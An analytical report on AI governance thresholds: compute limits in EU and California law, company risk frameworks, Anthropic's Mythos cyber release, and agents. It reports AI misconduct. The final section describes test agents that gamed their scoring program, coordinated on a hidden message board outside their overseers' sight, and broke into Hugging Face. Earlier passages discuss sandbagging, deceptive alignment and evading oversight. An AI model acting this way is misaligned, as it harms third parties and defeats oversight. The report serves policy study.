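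A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 60% of the EU's threshold and 6% of California's. The formula also works well on real models. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

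Answering a question takes only the prediction step, so it requires compute of about 2 × parameters × tokens. A reasoning model writes out its working first, and this can be far longer than the answer.

| For the model with 100 billion parameters | Short answer | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Computation for one answer | 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
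| Answers that would together use as much computation as training did | 30 billion | 300 million |

The cost of an answer has risen a hundredfold, but the figure that decides the model's legal status is the same. (The approximation ignores the computation needed to read the question, and some extra work that long texts require.)

### How much longer reasoning is worth

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that greater ability comes from more pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites research in which ten times as much test-time compute often improved performance as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. As a rule of thumb, he suggests a value in between, which works out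 at about five times as much pretraining.

By that rule, the hundredfold increase in the table has about the same effect as 5 × 5 = 25 times as much pretraining. The model would perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above both the European and the American thresholds, although its official count is below both. With the lowest value in Ord's range, it would perform like one trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold. Ord gives a more extreme example, in which a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times the usual computation for each answer and performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

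Many methods stop helping after a certain amount of reasoning, and it takes research to raise that limit. OpenAI had made progress by early 2025, when its o3 model made use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Longer reasoning helps most with tasks that have many steps or answers that are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and may not help a model write a better eulogy.

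Once training has ended, a company can use the same chips to run a very large number of copies of an ordinary model. If a reasoning model needs a hundred times more computation for each answer, the company can run only a hundredth as many copies. Anyone who stole the weights would also have to pay for this extra computation. A model that reasons at length may therefore be more dangerous when one well-funded group uses it, but less dangerous when it is available to everyone.

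Lawmakers could add test-time compute to the count. Ord thinks this would cause serious problems, because a threshold is supposed to sort models, and the new total would depend on how people use them. One customer could push a model over the threshold by asking harder questions. Ord suggests covering any model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, plus any model above a lower figure, perhaps 10²⁴, that its developer has trained to use long reasoning. He concedes that this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear boundaries.

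The EU counts some of the computation that models use to reason. A developer can have a model reason at length, then train the next model on its best answers. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, the cumulative total includes "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning", so the computation used to generate those answers counts towards the new model's total. The total doesn't include the computation used later, when customers run the new model.

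### Reinforcement learning, distillation, algorithms and tools

Developers make reasoning models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and further training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pretraining, the first stage of training. They wrote that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case that they knew of, so measuring it seemed hardly worth the effort. That advice has aged badly because developers now rely much more on later training.

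The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmark results, rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI also found that METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Since the same models use both extra training and longer answers, the timing can't show how much each contributed to the gain.

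Distillation creates a different gap. A developer first trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" on the teacher's answers. The law firm Fenwick, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, notes that the student can be nearly as capable while staying under 10²⁵ FLOP. Outsiders can also train an existing model further, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning usually costs less than 1% as much as the original pretraining. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below the EU's threshold, while the full-sized o1 and o3 were probably above it.

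Better algorithms weaken the link between training compute and capability more steadily. They made training 2.8 times more efficient each year, according to the estimate Anthropic used in 2024. At that rate, reaching the same performance takes a tenth of the computation after about 27 months. A model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when President Biden signed the 2023 order would have needed about 10²⁵ by January 2026.

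Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included some of the most capable models of their time, and some took far less. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times as much training compute as GPT-4.

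McCandlish attributed many recent gains to algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), the low figures include reinforcement learning and other later training, so a narrow way of counting doesn't explain them.

An average such as 2.8 can be misleading for a particular developer. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a method improves efficiency by 10% in a tiny run but fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP. If real methods behave like this, efficiency improves fastest among the large models that these laws are meant to cover.

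Tools add ability with hardly any training. A company can connect a finished model to a search engine, let it run its own code, or have several copies check one another's work. Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 that improvements made after the main training, including fine-tuning, can add as much ability as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. For the model with 100 billion parameters, that would be equivalent to 3 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These estimates predate today's agents, whose use has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole.

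Multiplying all these gains together would be wrong because some may overlap. If a tool checks a program, for instance, a model may not need to use 50,000 tokens checking it.

### The debate over compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler knew about most of these weaknesses in 2024, and called training compute a crude proxy for risk. They defended it only as a way to choose which models get a closer look, and said tests of the model should determine which safeguards it needs. Selecting some harmless models is acceptable, though their developers lose time on paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous one is much worse, because people outside the company might then never examine it.

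A fixed compute threshold can become too low as training budgets grow, because more models cross it, many of them no longer remarkable. It can also become too high as algorithms improve, because dangerous models can then be trained with less compute. Heim and Koessler, who published four months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, therefore saw reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. They advised regulators to update it and add other measures over time, and they expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually.

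Hooker was much more critical of fixed compute thresholds, which she called "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", partly because researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. A threshold that is too low gives regulators too many models to examine, while one that is too high has no practical effect. No model in use met the American threshold in July 2024. She also thought the laws were too vague about how to count compute, which encourages developers to choose a method that keeps them under the limit.

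Her best-known evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, so this is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks. By the formula above, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the roughly 5.3 × 10²³ needed to train a model with 176 billion parameters on only 500 billion tokens.

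Epoch AI tested its own methods by estimating the training compute of several models from their benchmark scores and comparing the estimates with the true figures. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold, but it scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it. Other estimates were too low, and the average error was a factor of 2.2. Epoch AI did not try the method on reasoning models.

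Hooker proposed replacing the fixed figure with one that adjusts each year to cover a set percentage of new models. She also proposed combining compute with several measures of performance in a risk index. The moving threshold would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be covered, since that would depend on what other developers released. The threshold would also cover the same share of models whether most of them were dangerous or none were. The index would probably track risk better, though much of it couldn't be measured until the model existed.

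Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about what the thresholds were for. They were right, since both the 2023 order and the EU Act mainly used compute to trigger reporting and testing. But events have supported Hooker's point that a fixed number can quickly go out of date. American lawmakers kept 10²⁶, and by 2026 a leading developer could make some of the world's most capable models without reaching it. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on a threshold of 10²⁶ alone. Missing a case that should be covered is a more serious failure for a filter than including one that shouldn't be.

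*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a view that now has support on both sides. On this view, training thresholds are still useful for deciding where to look first, but they aren't enough on their own, and governments also need some way to oversee how people run models.

### How many models cross each threshold

The EU's lower threshold has held up better at catching capable models, though it also covers more models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and its list of large models give counts up to about mid-2025. Kumar and Manning (2025) made a separate forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

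| Training compute | Models identified by about mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| above 10²³ FLOP | at least 324 | none given here |
| above 10²⁵ FLOP | 33, with 22 more possible | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) |
| above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 with estimates this high | about 30 by the start of 2027 (Epoch AI); 81 by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) |

Epoch AI listed two models above 10²⁶. The first was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. The second was Claude Opus 4, though Epoch AI labelled that estimate speculative. For the start of 2027, Epoch AI forecast about 10 such models if investment slowed and about 80 if it boomed. Its central forecast assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year.

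McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much computation goes into Claude, which casts some doubt on the forecasts for 10²⁶. He also said that leading companies keep their figures secret for competitive reasons. Developers can easily measure their own training compute, but the public can't easily check it because outsiders have to infer it from hardware, prices or benchmark scores. These methods will overestimate how much computation a more efficient developer used.

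### What regulators have added to the figure

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The law now relies on computation for three tests, the other two being the much higher systemic-risk threshold and the one-third test for modified models.

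The EU can apply its stricter duties to distilled models because its compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. As Fenwick points out, regulators can also use indicators and benchmarks to establish those capabilities. A student model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore still face the stricter duties, and a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that they shouldn't apply. In California, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP is outside the category however capable it is. The EU's threshold is easier to keep using as it ages, because officials can correct its mistakes one model at a time without changing the number.

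California lawmakers also added a test of company size. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they raised the revenue cutoff for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. Revenue is hard to disguise and doesn't depend on algorithms. But a developer has the heaviest duties only if it meets both tests, so the revenue test narrows the law and can't extend it to capable models that fall below the compute threshold.

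Anthropic supported Senate Bill 53 and called its 10²⁶ threshold a starting point. Since June 2026, IT之家 reports, the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, along with attention to what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, but the efficiency claim also flatters the company. By Anthropic's estimate of algorithmic progress, the lower threshold would need another tenfold cut in a little over two years.

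California's government has been considering more direct tests than training compute. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations for independent safety checks throughout training, development and use. The state would also be able to limit AI systems that design their own successors. That limit would depend on what a system does, regardless of its training compute.

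Two company scientists have discussed replacing compute with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a newly pretrained model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and wait at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Unlike a plain count of FLOP, loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. But Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and he sees several other drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss also stays the same however long a finished model reasons.

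### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

These problems don't show that capability thresholds have failed, because those thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on how much compute its developer used to train it. Suppose the model with 100 billion parameters can help a biology student produce a known pathogen, but only when it reasons at length. It is below every compute threshold for the most powerful models, but it would still cross Anthropic's threshold for weapons, which depends on how much help the student gets.

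Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guesses that Claude Opus 4.6, the subject of Anthropic's sabotage report, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If he is right, the capability threshold has already led to a published risk report on a model that California's definition would have left out.

Reasoning models make capability thresholds harder to apply. A tester has to decide how long to let a model reason, and one who stops at 1,000 tokens may miss an ability that appears at 100,000. Anthropic's 2024 policy addresses this in principle by having testers match the effort of a realistic attacker. But as computation gets cheaper, a realistic attacker can afford more of it, so a test that was thorough one year may be too short the next, even if the model hasn't changed.

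## 2025 to 2026: risk categories added, dropped and redefined in company policies

A capability threshold doesn't depend on how anyone counts computation, but someone has to decide which capabilities need one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all changed their lists of risks in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI ended up with two lists, one in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU.

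| Risk | OpenAI's own framework (April 2025) | OpenAI's legal framework (May 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | two thresholds | three tiers | two thresholds | two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | research only | listed, without tiers of their own | same thresholds as biological and chemical | none |
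| Cyberattack | two thresholds | three tiers | one threshold | none |
| Manipulation | none | listed, without tiers | one exploratory threshold | none |
| Models that work against human control | research only | three tiers, mostly exploratory | one threshold | one threshold |
| Automated AI research | two thresholds | part of the tiers for loss of control | two thresholds | one threshold |

The three companies agree on having thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research, but disagree about whether to have them for manipulation and cyberattack.

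### How OpenAI decides what to track

OpenAI tracks a dangerous ability, which means testing for it and preparing safeguards in advance, if the risk meets five criteria:

- It is plausible, so OpenAI can describe how the ability would lead to severe harm.
- It is measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
- It is severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
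- It is new, in that nobody could have caused the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- Its harm is immediate, or becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

Help with biological weapons meets all five of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk. For example, OpenAI can test whether a model gives useful advice at each stage from the first idea to the release of a pathogen, and an epidemic can't be undone. The other two tracked areas are cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

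OpenAI sets two thresholds for each area it tracks. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a danger with no real precedent, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI says it would halt development at that point, because it hasn't yet worked out what safeguards would be adequate. The company dropped the "low" and "medium" levels it had in 2023 because they played no practical part in its work.

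Abilities that fail the criteria can become research categories. There are five:

- carrying out a long attack without human direction
- deliberately underperforming on tests, known as sandbagging
- surviving and copying itself without help
- undermining safeguards
- helping with nuclear or radiological weapons

OpenAI promises to study these, develop ways to measure them and publish summaries where feasible. Some also affect its decisions. If a model sandbags, for example, testers must work around this or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

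OpenAI moved nuclear risk from its tracked categories to its research categories because fissile material is hard to get and because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so a company can't study the risk fully. The second reason concerns only OpenAI's ability to measure the danger, not its size. This is a weakness in the criteria, since a very severe risk can lose its threshold partly because a company lacks the means to test for it.

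A risk can be measurable without having a clear pass mark. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies, found no clear mapping between OpenAI's thresholds and particular tests or numbers. OpenAI sets indicative scores for its automated tests, but its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, judges all the evidence.

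OpenAI also changed when it tests its models. The 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework required tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that reasoning methods let the company improve models often, sometimes without major new training runs. OpenAI now tests new models before release, along with any distilled model that turns out unexpectedly capable. This revision clearly followed a change in the technology, coming seven months after the release of o1-preview.

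### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's list and partly returns

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, one of its four original risk categories, and didn't make it a research category. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its new criteria, which cover only what it defines as severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The company restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates covert influence operations. It also supported state bills on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

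OpenAI didn't go through the five criteria one by one, but persuasion would have trouble meeting some of them. Propaganda rarely kills thousands of people directly. It also works slowly enough for journalists and opponents to respond, and governments were running influence campaigns long before 2021. In practice, a test of the model alone can't show whether a campaign would succeed, because that also depends on fake accounts and on reaching an audience.

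These reasons are stronger for removing the lower levels than for removing the top one. The 2023 standard for "critical" was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. Such a model could cause severe harm, and investigators might not notice the harm until many people had used it. OpenAI could have kept the critical level as a warning and dropped the rest.

The EU's Code of Practice differs from OpenAI's policy. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), signatories must always treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore can't use its own criteria to exclude manipulation.

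Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, two months after the EU published the Code. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

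Google DeepMind accepts that manipulation has the features that make it a poor fit for OpenAI's list: the harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself. Google DeepMind considers these reasons to avoid very costly security, whereas under OpenAI's last criterion they are reasons not to track a risk at all. Google DeepMind's approach seems better suited to an uncertain danger, because it keeps a test in place while researchers find out how serious the problem is.

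Harmful manipulation then reappeared in OpenAI's legal framework, thirteen months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how its practices fit the new laws, and that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The bar for severe harm is much lower in the legal framework than in the Preparedness Framework, and severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The legal framework's broad definition of manipulation covers election interference and campaigns to sway public opinion.

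However, the entry commits OpenAI to little. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for the other three risks, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It gives no tiers for manipulation and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. The law put manipulation back on the list but did not restore the threshold, and it is hard to think of a model that OpenAI would have to hold back because of this entry.

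### Google DeepMind's threshold for models that resist control

In February 2025 Google DeepMind added deceptive alignment to version 2.0 of its framework. This is the risk that a model appears to cooperate while deliberately working against human control. Manipulation and weapons are mainly dangers from people who misuse a model, but a deceptively aligned model could cause harm even if every user had good intentions.

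In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced tracked capability levels. These sit below its Critical Capability Levels and cover harm that would be significant but not severe. There are two so far. One is for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other is for "stealth and situational awareness", and a model reaches it if both of these are true:

1. It can discover and use relevant details of the setting in which it is running.
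2. It can get around basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out its significantly undermining human control.

Once a model reaches this level, Google DeepMind periodically assesses the remaining risk. The assessment covers what the model can do, what it tends to do, and risky uses of it inside Google, such as automating AI research. If the risk from internal use is too high, the company adds safeguards, which might include monitoring the model's written reasoning. A Critical Capability Level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that severe risks have fallen to an acceptable level.

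The same version merged misalignment, which had been a separate exploratory category, with automated AI research. The two are connected because a model that does much of a company's research may be able to influence how the company trains and tests its successors. Anthropic describes this as the most likely near-term setting in which its own threshold on sabotage by misaligned models would apply.

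A drawback of the merger is that stealth now triggers only the lower level, while both higher levels in the combined category depend on how much a model contributes to AI research. A model that was excellent at evading oversight but mediocre at research would stay at the lower level. That may be reasonable if the two abilities develop together, but they may not.

Anthropic defines its sabotage threshold partly by how a model is used. The model must have extensive access to sensitive assets, and people must rely on it heavily. A company could therefore cross the threshold by giving an existing model more access. Between versions 3.1 and 3.4, Anthropic changed the heading from "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" to "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" but kept the same definition.

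Google DeepMind's other thresholds became less specific. In 2024, one covered a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations. In 2026, the single cyber threshold covers a model that gives enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional severe harm. Google DeepMind also dropped its fixed testing intervals from 2024. It now assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. These changes support the expectation that company thresholds become vaguer over time.

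### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has been the most stable company threshold, and OpenAI uses a similar one. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it gives novices with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The 2026 legal framework contains the same definition.

Under OpenAI's 2023 wording, a model was also "high" if it helped an expert develop a new threat. The 2025 version removed this criterion from "high" and counts such help only towards "Critical", and only if the new threat is "highly dangerous". Help with a moderately dangerous new agent could therefore have crossed a threshold in 2023 but reach neither "high" nor "Critical" in 2025.

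Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections, which included stronger security and new filters, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, which was enough under its 2024 policy. OpenAI has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

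Because of this precaution, vague wording brings safeguards forward. A company has to show that its model hasn't crossed a threshold, and vagueness makes that harder. If the company instead needed proof that the model had crossed, vagueness would let it delay. The company can still change the safeguards that the threshold requires, however.

Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security requirements eight days before the release. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee set on stealing the model, from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. The previous text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision and reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than through theft. That may well be right, but the change weakened the requirement because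 it allowed security that such an employee could defeat, which the old standard did not.

The threshold for new kinds of weapon has been much less stable. Anthropic added it in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The wording had changed by version 3.1 in April 2026, and Anthropic rewrote it again in version 3.3 that May.

| Part of the threshold | Version 3.1 | Since version 3.3 |
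|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "significantly help" threat actors | "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Whom it helps | for example, moderately resourced teams with expert support | a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| How bad the weapon could be | far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
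| Point of comparison | none given | a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The new wording is easier to apply than "significantly help" because an assessor can ask whether the team would still need to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists who could design the weapon and see it through to use. The company's threshold became more precise, contrary to the general expectation.

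Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from a service that monitors companies' terms, reports that Anthropic called it a clarification in a later document on its model Claude Opus 4.8. Two invented models show that it was more than that:

- The first saves an expert team a year of work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs a leading specialist. This model crosses the old threshold and not the new one.
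- The second replaces the specialist entirely, for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19. It crosses the new threshold and not the old one.

The revision therefore weakened the threshold in one respect and extended it in another. The weakening probably matters more at first, because a model is likely to give significant help before it can replace a world-leading expert. Anthropic's planned safeguards for this threshold stayed the same, so the revision affects when they are required.

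### Cyberattack: the risk missing from Anthropic's table

The threshold table in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has four rows: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no row for cyberattacks. OpenAI has tracked cybersecurity since 2023, and Google DeepMind has had cyber thresholds since 2024.

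The omission soon mattered. On 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Over the following weeks, the company used it to find thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker remotely crash a machine by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn ordinary user access into complete control. Anthropic says the model found nearly all the flaws without human steering and developed many of the attacks that exploit them.

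On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which reports the model's test results, attributes this decision largely to the model's cyber abilities. A footnote adds that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

Anthropic instead gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. It wanted defenders to repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The programme's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that wider access would require safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Anthropic planned to try these safeguards first on a less risky model. A later update, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, said that neither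 Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards.

General access came on 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, with the release of a model called Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). "Mythos-class" is Anthropic's name for models more capable than its Opus series. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for public use, and Mythos 5, which goes to selected partners, has some of those safeguards removed.

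When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this and similar rerouting affected fewer than 5% of sessions in early data. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, which would make the model respond as if it had no safeguards, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought that preventing all such jailbreaks was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

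Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. This resembles the record-keeping rule it removed from its policy in 2024.

The June safeguards also covered biology. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research. Mythos-class models had also beaten specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 as well. This is close to the protection across an expanded set of uses that the row on new weapons calls for. The table was relevant to the terms of the June release, though it had not caused the delay.

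### What the Mythos decision says about thresholds

*Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a LessWrong post, took the footnote as a sign that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter called this too pessimistic, arguing that Anthropic had limited access because of one specific threat, not because the model's general intelligence had become too great, which is the risk a scaling policy is meant to address.

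The commenter's distinction fits the policy's stated scope. In the policy, "catastrophic risk" means the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Many cyberattacks would fall far short of that. But in announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic warned that the spread of these cyber abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. The policy is meant to address dangerous capabilities, so it has a serious gap if it omits the one Anthropic found most alarming.

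The gap was also foreseeable. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, written a year earlier, classes a model as "High" if it automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, which Mythos Preview did. The model also came close to "Critical", which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI says it would halt development at that level. If Anthropic had adopted the same thresholds, it would have needed safeguards before release, and perhaps would have had to halt development.

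Anthropic concluded under its own thresholds that catastrophic risks remained low, and that assessment contained no reason to withhold the model from the public. The company found the danger because it tested cyber abilities anyway, and its leaders chose to act on it. Leaders under heavier commercial pressure could have released the model in April without violating any of the four thresholds.

One argument for leaving the matter to judgment is that Anthropic found a solution policy drafters in 2024 probably would not have thought of, which was to sell one model in two forms and send risky questions to an older one. A rigid cyber threshold might have kept the model from defenders as well as attackers. These are good reasons to leave the choice of safeguards open, but a policy can still list the danger, as OpenAI's framework does while letting staff choose most of the protections.

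The improvised approach also gave outsiders little to check. In April, Anthropic had in effect made an if-then commitment to allow general access once the safeguards were strong enough, but it had published no standard for "strong enough". When Britain's institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, nobody outside the company could say whether that result should have delayed the release.

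Vaguer wording might have covered Mythos Preview. Anthropic's first policy applied ASL-3 to any substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, so the model could arguably have qualified. Later versions named particular weapons, which made the policy more precise but lost some of this coverage. The OECD's principle on safety and security would also have applied, but it doesn't specify who should get access or when.

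Anthropic has a cyber threshold in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for California's law, which covers cyber offence and sorts models into tiers. Similarly, OpenAI leaves manipulation off its own chosen list of risks but includes it in the document it wrote for regulators. Companies wrote their thresholds before the laws existed, but the laws now determine some of the subjects they have to cover.

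Anthropic revised its main policy three times between the April announcement and July 2026 without adding a cyber row. Meanwhile it published a draft framework for judging cyber jailbreaks, and in October it set up three levels of access for security professionals. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page shows that it still divides one model into a public version and a restricted one. Some of the rules that most limit who can use the company's strongest models are therefore outside the policy that contains its thresholds.

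## 2025 to 2026: AI agents as a test of both kinds of rule

Company thresholds mostly describe what one model can do, and property lists mostly describe one system. AI agents fit neither description well, because an agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks at the result and can hand parts of the job to other agents.

Suppose a clinic asks an agent to cut its data storage bill. The agent has a second agent list every file nobody has opened for five years, then tells a third to delete them. The list is accurate and the third agent follows its instructions, but the clinic loses scans it must keep by law. Someone who checked each of the agents' messages separately might find nothing wrong. With a chatbot, the harm is usually in the answer itself, where a person or a classifier might catch it.

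### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Its staff meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents nevertheless shared a message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

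No human had asked for the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to trick the scoring program. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but believed the program would check how they got them. It did not check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

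Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July but weren't exposed until OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. There had been earlier signs. One OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May. In early July, heavy use by agents brought down an internal service, and security staff happened to wipe the board when they rebuilt the service. The leaders of that response didn't know the board existed, and agents had a new one running by 8 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists the company's ignorance of the attack among its main takeaways.

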